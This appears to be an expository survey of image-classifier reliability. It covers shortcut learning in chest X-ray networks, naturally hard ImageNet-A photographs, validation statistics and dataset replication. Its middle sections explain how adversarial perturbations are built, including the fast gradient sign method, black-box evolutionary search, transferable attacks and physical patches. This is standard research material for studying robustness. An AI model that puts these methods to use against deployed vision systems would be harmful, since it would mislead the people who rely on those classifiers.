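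Researchers trained a network on X-rays from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and the NIH, and measured how often it scored a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. It did so 93.1% of the time on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but 80.5% of the time on Mount Sinai's alone and 73.3% on the NIH's alone. On X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training images, the figure was 81.5%.

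The combined score is higher than either of its parts because most of the comparisons in the combined test are between hospitals. In roughly 73% of them, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH, so anyone who knows which hospital each patient came from can rank the pair correctly without looking at the lungs. In another 25% or so, both patients come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right. That adds up to about 86%, and Zech and colleagues got 86.1% from a rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate.

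Networks can easily tell which hospital an X-ray comes from. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. A metal marker that technicians place beside the patient was a strong clue, but removing it would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

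This doesn't show whether the pneumonia networks used the information. To find out, Zech and colleagues built five training collections. All five had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and they differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Score on new images from both hospitals | Score in Indiana |
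|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| 9% | 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

As the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals grew, the network did better on images from those hospitals, but it scored lower in Indiana than when the rates were equal. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because the collection there had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The original network, trained on both hospitals, also scored higher in Indiana than networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (75.6%) or the NIH alone (72.5%), so combining the hospitals had not ruined it. But combining them had made the combined test score a poor guide to how well the network would do elsewhere.

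Using X-rays from a single hospital would not have removed the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### Subgroups that an average conceals

Zech and colleagues also discuss pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by putting a tube in the chest, so many of the NIH X-rays with this label show a tube. A network might learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapsed lung. Patients who have not yet been treated would then be a hidden subgroup, a part of a class that the labels do not distinguish and on which the network does much worse.

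Suppose a test has 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 800 with a tube and 200 without. If the network detects 98% of those with a tube and 50% of those without, it detects 88.4% overall. Despite this overall rate, it misses half of the patients without a tube, who are the ones an emergency department needs it to find.

Rarer subgroups barely affect the average. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images for 1,000 classes, or about 50 per class. If 2% of the photographs of some animal show it on a beach, the validation set contains about one such photograph, and a network that always gets them wrong loses 0.002 percentage points of overall accuracy. The average loss used in training also gives a rare subgroup little weight. To measure accuracy on a subgroup, someone must first think of it and then collect and label enough examples.

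Large modern networks are also more accurate on some collections of photographs than on others. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a network from Meta, trained on 5.4 billion images with captions, that scored 85.4% on ImageNet without using ImageNet's labelled examples. It scored 62.3% on Dollar Street, a collection of images from under-represented populations. The two collections have different classes, so the gap isn't due only to whose surroundings the photographs show. But someone who had only the ImageNet score would not have known to expect the lower one.

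### Photographs chosen because networks fail on them

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched for such weaknesses by collecting unaltered photographs that networks get badly wrong. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse with one another and downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They discarded every image that ResNet-50 networks labelled correctly, and any for which the networks' confidence in the right class was above 15%. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear and picked out clear images by hand. Of 81,413 downloaded dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter and 80 after the final selection. The finished collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs.

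A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly. This result is weak evidence by itself, because the photographs were selected from those that another ResNet-50 had misclassified. The result for DenseNet-121 is stronger evidence. It played no part in the selection and also scored about 2%, although ordinary networks usually get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. The best network in the study, a Vision Transformer, reached 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%.

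Many of the errors seem to come from shortcuts. Networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and wooden surfaces with nails. A yellow object got the label "banana", and changing its colour corrected the label. In successive images of a swimming alligator, the label changed between unrelated classes, including "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Hendrycks and colleagues based these descriptions on looking through tens of thousands of images, so the descriptions don't show what share of the errors each shortcut caused.

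By 2025, the collection was no longer very difficult for the best networks. *Perception Encoder* reports 92.6% for its largest network and 90.5% for SigLIP 2. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network that learned mainly from images without labels or captions and came close behind. Size mattered a great deal. The smallest Perception Encoder, with about a twentieth as many weights in its image network, scored 62.4%. Changes to the training method also helped, and some improved results on unusual photographs two or three times as much as on standard ImageNet.

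The new networks could still have natural adversarial examples of their own despite these scores. ImageNet-A contains photographs that networks from 2019 or earlier misclassified. Repeating the search with a 2026 network as the filter would, by construction, produce a collection that this network misclassifies, though it would probably mean searching through far more photographs. Some of the old test photographs may also have ended up in training collections of billions of web images.

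### What larger models still get wrong

Scale and better training have mostly fixed gross errors on clear photographs of common objects in unusual settings, as well as the strongest bias towards texture. Rare categories remain hard. The largest Perception Encoder scored only 41.1% on iNaturalist, a collection with 2,101 narrowly defined classes. Progress on photographs also doesn't transfer reliably to medical images. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found that larger versions of DINOv3 did not consistently do better on them, and that DINOv3 was much weaker than specialised networks on microscope slides of tissue.

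Faulty labels exaggerate the error rates of chat models that accept images. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled the images of 625 ImageNet classes. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rose from 76.4% to 82.4% with the new labels, while EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 90%. On photographs with a single listed object and a wrong official label, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%. EVA-02's lead on the old labels therefore came partly from learning ImageNet's labelling habits, which are a kind of shortcut.

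Language can also provide a shortcut. Someone who has read a lot about bananas can answer "yellow" without checking the picture. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested models on images of objects in unusual colours. The models reported the colour shown in 64% to 79% of the clear images, whereas a person with normal colour vision would hardly ever get this wrong.

The newest models have also been tested on simpler visual skills, such as counting points, matching shapes and completing jigsaws. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard versions of 24 such tasks and 80.6% on changed versions. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 71.3% to 48.7%. These tasks don't involve labelling images by category, and the changed versions may simply be harder, so the results are only indirect evidence that unfamiliar images still cause extra errors.

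### When the surroundings are good evidence

People use surroundings too. A hiker who glimpses a reddish animal in a wood will think of a fox before a cat, and will usually be right. If a network does the same, it isn't obvious that it has made a mistake, even when the animal turns out to be a cat.

Suppose cats are four times as likely as foxes to produce a particular blurred image, but foxes outnumber cats nine to one in woodland photographs. The odds in woodland are then 9 to 4 in favour of a fox, a probability of 69%, so "fox" is the best answer. In a garden full of trees where the two animals are equally common, the same image has an 80% probability of showing a cat. A classifier that relies on habitat and still assumes nine foxes for every cat, which was reasonable in woodland, will get most of these blurred animals wrong.

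A clear view of an animal should also outweigh its habitat. If the visible features are 10,000 times as likely for a cat as for the alternative, nine-to-one odds against a cat based on the habitat hardly matter. A network that can't recognise a cow in plain view on a beach gives the surroundings far too much weight, even if cows are rare there.

The same reasoning partly defends the pneumonia networks, because a patient at Mount Sinai really was more likely to have pneumonia. But a doctor there already knows which hospital it is and wants to know which of its patients have pneumonia, so the relevant score is 80.5%, not 93.1%. The chest tube is harder to explain if a bad shortcut is defined as one that stops working in new places. A tube may predict a collapsed lung at every hospital, but doctors insert it only after finding the collapse. As Zech and colleagues note, a network that exploits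 common medical practice might work well everywhere and still be of little clinical use.

No general rule makes shape a proper cue and texture an improper one. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images relied more on texture and networks for medical images more on colour, which may suit those images. Whether a cue is acceptable depends on what the user wants to learn. A biologist sorting photographs from a well-studied valley can benefit from a classifier that uses habitat as a cue. But if the biologist wants to find out whether a species has moved into new territory, the same classifier is most likely to mislabel the animals they are looking for.

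## How small deliberate changes alter the label

A classifier that relies on habitat makes mistakes on unaltered photographs. A small change designed to cause an error will usually also make the classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the class that the network gives it. Suppose this class is correct. An adversarial example is another image, x + δ, that satisfies two conditions:

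f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ lists the change to each pixel value, ‖δ‖ is the size of the whole change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use. The altered pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. An attack is targeted if it has to produce one particular wrong label, such as "fox", and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

The size of a change can be measured in several ways. The usual measure, the L∞ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 4/255 lets an attacker shift every value in the image by up to four of the 255 steps between the minimum and maximum. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm is the number of values that change. A bright sticker in one corner is small under L0 but about as large as possible under L∞, so a network that resists one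 kind of change may fail against another.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, define an adversarial example as an image designed to cause a mistake. They warn that the change doesn't have to be invisible, and that the definition doesn't require people and the network to disagree about the image. They count a label as a mistake if it differs from the one people gave the unaltered image, which assumes that the change was too small to alter what the image shows.

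The definition doesn't specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how changing each pixel value would affect the loss. Training uses the same calculus, but to adjust the weights instead of the image. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. An attacker who can see the network's scores can use trial and error instead. Reznik and colleagues made their test images this way, with an evolutionary search that tried 22 candidates at a time and moved towards the ones that worked best. An attacker who can't see even the scores can design the change on a different network and hope that it also works on the target.

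### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported that small deliberate changes to an image can alter the label a deep classifier gives it. For a given image and a chosen wrong class, they looked for the smallest change that would produce that class. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong class, and searched for a weighting that kept the change small but still produced the chosen class.

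Szegedy and colleagues found a nearly invisible change that altered the label for every image they tried, on every network. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled altered photographs "ostrich". Over 64 images, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness levels out of 255. They picked the published examples at random.

Networks can tolerate random changes much larger than the deliberate ones that fool them. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white. The digits became hardly readable, yet 51% still got the right label. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. They suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" among the possible images, which random sampling would almost never hit.

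### Many tiny changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation that needs no pockets and applies even to a single weighted sum. Suppose a classifier computes fox's lead over cat from 150,528 pixel values, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the signs raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, all by 4/255. Each change adds 0.01 × 4/255, or about 0.000157, to fox's lead, and together they add 23.6.

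If the shifts go up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of n random terms typically grows with the square root of n, which is about 388 here, so the lead moves by only about 0.06. An aimed change of the same size at every pixel has about 388 times the effect.

A change of one brightness level, the smallest that an ordinary image file can store, shifts the lead by 5.9 points if the attacker chooses its direction. That is enough to turn a three-point lead for cat, which gave 94.6% confidence in the running example, into a 2.9-point lead for fox.

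In general, changing each pixel value by ε in the direction that helps the attack moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. The same ε therefore has a larger effect in a larger image, unless the weights are proportionally smaller.

A deep network is not one weighted sum, but a ReLU network is a patchwork of them, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are linear enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

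δ = ε × sign(slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value)

Each pixel value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On ImageNet, a step of 0.007 made a network label a panda "gibbon". On handwritten digits, a much larger step of 0.25 left the digits readable, but one network mislabelled 89.4% of the images with an average confidence of 97.6%. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on digits with random shifts of that size, it still mislabelled 86.2% of the attacked images. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because random shifts barely change the score and so give the network little to learn from.

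The strongest evidence against the linear account comes from measuring the network's linear regions. If the account were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they do not, and that a path in the adversarial direction crosses more boundaries between regions than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear account's basic assumption. That seems too strong, because the one-step attack needs only a roughly constant slope, and a path can cross many boundaries while the slope changes only a little at each. But attacks that take many small steps and recalculate the slope each time work better than a single step, so the changes in slope do matter.

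### Patterns that people do not use

The linear calculation explains how tiny changes add up, but not why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. One answer is that faint patterns in the pixels do predict the label.

Suppose fox photographs contain a fixed pattern of pixel values one brightness level lighter or darker than average, and cat photographs contain its negative. Ordinary variation at each pixel is 50 levels, so nobody could see the pattern. But a weighted sum over 150,528 values would have a signal of 150,528 and noise of about 50 × 388 = 19,400, if the variation is independent from pixel to pixel. A classifier using this sum would almost never pick the wrong animal. An attacker could reverse its answer by shifting each value two levels against the pattern.

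*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that real photographs contain many patterns of this kind. The paper defines a feature as any function g that turns an image x into a number, and writes the two possible labels as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if the average of y × g(x) is positive, which means it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst change to every image that the budget allows. The faint pattern above is useful but not robust. Standard training uses useful features whether or not they are robust, because both kinds lower the loss.

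To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training collection that looks completely mislabelled:

1. They took a photograph of, say, a dog and chose another class, such as "cat".
2. They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network labelled it "cat". A person would still see a dog.
3. They stored the altered photograph under the label "cat".
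4. They trained a new network on nothing but such images, then tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The second network did far better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
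|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones. The last row is the most convincing. In that version, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from what people can see would call real dogs cats and do worse than chance. In the random version, the visible object is unrelated to the new label, but the alterations may have added slight traces of the new class to the robust features too. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for only a small amount of accuracy.

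Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an attack-resistant network still predicted the label. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy on unaltered photographs and considerable resistance to attack. The vulnerability therefore depends on the training images as well as the training method.

Not every adversarial example works through useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fooled one network but not others, and that a new network could not learn the classes from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as flaws specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns in the other examples should be called "useful", since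 the experiments extracted them from networks that had learned from labels. Still, the relabelling experiment shows at least that an attack can insert patterns that help another network recognise unaltered photographs. These patterns are similar to the shortcuts that link snow with shovels, except that people can't find them by looking at the photographs.

### Attacks that carry over to other networks and to objects

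Shared features would also explain why a change designed for one network often fools another. In early work, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes designed for one small handwritten-digit network gave a second network a 20.3% error rate, although larger random noise caused no errors. Some changes also worked on networks trained on entirely different images.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation by training five network designs on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the ResNet-50, as expected if attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn the same fragile features.

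Attackers can design one change to fool several networks at once, which makes it more likely to fool a network they have never seen. This works even when the change is very small. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) shifted pixel values by at most two levels out of 255. A network that was not used to design the changes still favoured the intended wrong class over another wrong class 85.3% of the time.

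Adversarial examples can also work in the physical world. Elsayed and colleagues report that Kurakin and colleagues photographed altered images and found that many still fooled a classifier despite changes in lighting and camera. Others then designed alterations to withstand rotation and changes of viewpoint, and a network labelled one of the resulting objects, a 3D-printed turtle, "rifle". Brown and colleagues made a patch that caused networks to answer "toaster" when it was placed in a scene. The patch was conspicuous and looked somewhat like a toaster.

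More recent methods need less access to the model and produce less obvious changes. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 attack by Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper on object detectors, which are programs that locate things in a picture. The attack searches among the natural-looking images that an image generator can produce, and needs no access to the detector's weights.

### The region that a network calls "cat"

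A third explanation starts from the set of all images that a network would confidently label "cat". Salvatore and colleagues measured how many dimensions this set has, which is roughly the number of independent ways its members vary. They included every possible grid of pixel values that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, whether or not it looks like anything.

To sample the set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the classifier's confidence in "cat" until it passed 90%. They then found the independent directions in which the resulting images varied and the variance λ along each. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is (sum of λ)² ÷ (sum of λ²). It ranges from 1, when the images vary in only one direction, to 3,072, when they vary equally in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image.

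| Network | Pixel values per image | Dimensions of a class's region | Dimensions of real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the network's region. The network's figure is only a lower bound because a reliable estimate would need an impossibly large number of samples. For CLIP, which has no fixed classes, the researchers replaced the confidence threshold with a minimum similarity between image and text, about twice what real photographs usually reach. The region for a string of random letters was as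 large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

According to Salvatore and colleagues, adversarial examples exist because such a region fills so much of the space that every other image is close to it. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid includes the term (D − d)/6, so it falls as d rises. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. The simulated distances follow the right trend but are too large, since shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a squared distance of only 3.

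Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions of this explanation on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks that resist attack better should have regions with fewer dimensions, and regions with fewer dimensions should be further from a random starting image. Both predictions held, and they found the same trends on ImageNet. Distances to the regions were slightly shorter from real photographs than from random noise, but the two were closely correlated.

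Even the most resistant networks had regions of about 250 dimensions, far more than the 10 or so of real photographs. In one of these networks, the regions for horse, dog and deer had only 80 to 140 dimensions, and some images sampled from them looked like the animals. Samples from regions with many more dimensions looked like noise.

These results show that ordinary networks confidently label an enormous variety of meaningless images. It is less certain whether this causes their vulnerability, because training against attacks changes many things about a network, and the number of dimensions may fall as a side effect. The 90% threshold is also stricter for resistant networks, which usually give only 60% to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 images they label correctly.

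The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 comes from photographs, which are only some of the images a person would call a cat. People still recognise a cat after faint noise has changed every pixel, so the region of images they call a cat must extend at least a little way in all 3,072 directions.

The three explanations are more compatible than their proponents sometimes suggest. Linearity explains how a small change can have a large effect, and useful but fragile features explain why training favours such sensitivity and why attacks transfer. The geometric account describes the resulting regions and adds a measurable sign of progress. It also explains why noise can get a confident label as easily as a slightly altered photograph, which the other two leave unexplained.

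Engineers and mathematicians at the University of Iowa (2026) offer another explanation. They attribute the weakness to "feature compression", in which a trained network bases its answer on a small subset of the meaningful features. Suppose two classes differ by the same amount in each of 10,000 features. To mislead a classifier that uses all of them, an attacker has to make a Euclidean change ten times as large as for a classifier that uses only 100. On this view, a network is fragile partly because it ignores good evidence, in addition to relying on fragile evidence.

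### What the impossibility theorems assume

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit on the robustness of every possible classifier, including a person who labels pictures on a screen. The limit applies to any class that contains at most half of all possible images. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, it implies that more than 97.7% of the images in such a class can be given a different label by changing no more than 583 of their 150,528 pixel values.

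The proof relies on the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, the region around a set of images contains many times more images than the set itself. If a sizeable share of the "cat" images were far from the edge of their class, everything within that distance of them would also be in the class, so the class would have to be larger than it is.

The theorem counts all possible images equally, and nearly all of them look like static. It therefore limits the share of all "cat" images that can be robust, but a classifier could fail on almost all the noise in its "cat" class and still be robust on every photograph of a cat. In the Euclidean version of the theorem, less than 2.3% of a class can withstand every change of length 6.03. Shifting all 150,528 values by 4/255 gives a length of 6.09, yet the attack-resistant Swin-L keeps the right label for 62.3% of ImageNet photographs under 4/255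 shifts. The two results are compatible because Swin-L's score covers only photographs and because a Euclidean budget also permits large changes to a few pixels.

In this theorem, too, a small change can be visible. Dai and Gifford draw a thin outline of a parachute over random static. The outline changes only a tiny share of the pixels, but anyone can see it. Human vision has to respond to some small changes, or people couldn't read line drawings. The theorem rules out a classifier that ignores every small change, but not one that responds to the same small changes as people do.

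In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that, for a specific kind of convolutional network, one step along the slope changes the label of a given input with a probability of at least 95%. For typical inputs, the length of the step is 1/√n of the input's length, up to a constant factor, where n is the number of input values. With 150,528 values, 1/√n is about 1/388.

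The proof resembles the linear explanation. It shows that the network's output is not too large, that its slope is not too small, and that the slope changes little nearby. A short step in the right direction must therefore push the output past zero, where the label changes.

This theorem applies to untrained networks with random weights, two classes, a fixed number of layers, limits on the width of each layer and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU. It shows that such networks are normally vulnerable before training, but not whether training can remove the vulnerability.

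### Alterations that sway people

If adversarial examples insert real evidence for the wrong class, people might respond to some of it too. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people, who saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and had to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The researchers blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye, then designed each alteration to fool ten networks at once. The alterations were visible, shifting pixel values by 32 levels out of 255, but people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label.

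People made more mistakes on the altered pictures, but this may have been because the pictures were harder to see. To check, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures in which only the alteration was turned upside down. The upside-down alteration hardly affected networks, and people made fewer mistakes with it than with the upright one. Veerabadran and colleagues, who report an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, estimate the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

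In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the intended answer more often than chance, which a loss of picture quality alone can't explain.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In the clearest experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, each altered towards a different wrong class. The researchers might ask which of two nearly identical omelettes looked more like a cat. When they asked about the other class instead, people's choices shifted towards the other picture, so people weren't just picking the more distorted one.

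The effect was reliable even when no pixel value changed by more than two levels, but it was tiny. People chose the intended picture 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while the network chose it 85.3% of the time in the same comparison. People made few mistakes when they had to name what a single altered picture showed, even with changes of 16 levels.

Earlier experiments had conflicting results. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) concluded that people can often work out which label a machine gave to a strange or altered image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replied that the agreement between people and machines was weak, that much of it came from educated guesses based on features such as colour, and that it fell almost to chance under stricter controls. The paired pictures answer part of this objection, because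 both versions show the same subject in nearly the same colours. They suggest that people and classifiers are both sensitive to faint patterns, but that these patterns affect classifiers far more.

Changes designed with an attack-resistant network can affect people more strongly. *L-WISE* (2024) describes work by Gaziv and colleagues in which fairly small changes of this kind made people see a different category. Such images violate the assumption that a small change leaves the true class the same. If most people now see a dog in what began as a photograph of a cat, a network that labels it "dog" is arguably correct, but a test that keeps the old label will still count an error.

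## What validation can guarantee

A classifier may label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly even if a change of two brightness levels can fool it, because ordinary photographs almost never contain the change that fools it. Validation measures how often the classifier labels ordinary photographs correctly. If four assumptions hold, validation also gives an upper limit that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed.

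### The bound and the rule of three

Let D be the source of the images that a classifier will meet in use, including how often each kind of image turns up. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the true error rate as an average over this source:

true error rate = average over D of 1[f(x) ≠ y]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and f(x) is the network's label. The 1[f(x) ≠ y] term equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the true error rate is its average over all the images the network will classify in use. Nobody can calculate this average, because most of those images don't exist yet, so a developer counts the errors on n test images instead. This count is a sound guide to the true rate if the test images are drawn independently from the same source as the images in use, their labels are correct, and the network was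 fixed before the test.

Every test image then has the same chance p of producing an error, like the toss of a biased coin. The chance of at least one error in n images is 1 − (1 − p)^n, a formula that Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply to programs such as flight controls. The chance of no errors is therefore (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect test:

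(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the network made k errors instead of none, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would have a 5% chance.

| Errors | Test images | Measured error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | about 1.18% |
| 0 | 50 | 0% | about 5.8% |
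| 0 | 3,000,000 | 0% | about 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The 95% means that if the error rate were above the bound, a result this good would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is different from a 95% probability that the error rate is below the bound.

With 10,000 images, chance has little effect on the measured accuracy. Recht and colleagues give a margin of error of at most one percentage point either way, whatever the network's accuracy. The calculation doesn't depend on how the network works or how many weights it has, which is why validation is useful for programs that nobody fully understands.

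ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. A network that labels all 50 correctly could still be wrong on 5.8% of images of that class in use. This bound applies only to a class chosen before the test. If the true error rate were 5.8% in all 1,000 classes, about 50 classes would show no errors by chance, and it would be a mistake to pick those out afterwards as the reliable ones.

Showing that a classifier makes fewer than one error per million images takes 3 million test images without an error. If one error occurs, it takes about 4.7 million.

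### Wrong labels and repeated scenes

With millions of images, wrong labels become a problem. CIFAR-10's labels are unusually accurate, with 54 known errors in 10,000. At that rate, 3 million images would include about 16,200 with wrong labels, and a perfect network would appear to misclassify all of them.

If a share e of the labels is wrong, the measured error rate can be up to e higher or lower than the true one. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, chance shifts the measured rate by less than half a percentage point, while about 12% of the official labels are wrong. The wrong labels usually shift it by far less than 12 points, because many of their effects cancel out. But the formula for the bound doesn't include label errors, so a developer has to estimate their effect separately.

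The independence assumption fails most obviously with video. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 3 million frames in 83 hours, but each frame is almost a copy of the one before. Suppose the recording contains 1,000 different scenes, and the network gets either all or none of the frames in each scene right. The test then has only 1,000 independent results, and the bound is 0.3% instead of 0.0001%.

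### A test repeated with new photographs

Recht and colleagues tested the assumption that test images resemble those in use, under conditions that should have favoured it. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Their new ImageNet set contains 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and they gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions.

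Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test. The best ImageNet network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error can't explain these drops, because even a 99.99% confidence interval extends no more than two points either way. The networks still ranked in almost the same order, and accuracy on the new ImageNet test was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. The original test was therefore a good way to compare networks, even though it predicted their error rates poorly.

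The new images were apparently a little harder. Crowd workers had looked at grids of photographs and selected those that showed a given class. Recht and colleagues used the share of workers who selected each image to build three versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool, all checked by hand for wrong labels.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers selecting an image | Average change in accuracy |
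|---|---|---|
| To match the selection rates of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images with the highest selection rates | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three are reasonable ways to test an ImageNet classifier, and they give results 14 points apart.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the first version. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the selection rates were noisy. Suppose the raw pool contains nine harder images, which half of all workers would select, for every easier image, which 80% would select. Then 57% of the images that get 8 votes out of 10 are harder ones. The original ImageNet images had already been filtered. If the proportions there were reversed, under 2% of the images with 8 votes would be harder ones.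 Matching images by their votes therefore puts more of the harder images in the new test, because some of them got high vote counts by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers and found average selection rates of 85.2% for the original test and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

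This means the classifiers handled new photographs better than the first results suggested, but it is less reassuring about validation. The two collections were built from the same website using the same written procedure, yet a difference that careful researchers had tried to remove still changed measured accuracy by about 8 points. Someone who installs a classifier in a new hospital or on a new road usually has much less control over the images.

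Errors in the labels add to the uncertainty. Volkov and colleagues examined images on which two unrelated models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. In the original ImageNet test, that answer contradicted the corrected label for 4.7% of these images, while in the new test it contradicted the official label for 11.2%. From this difference, they infer that at least 436 of the new test's 10,000 labels are wrong. The estimate assumes that the models make shared mistakes equally often on both tests, which is doubtful if the new photographs are harder.

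### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

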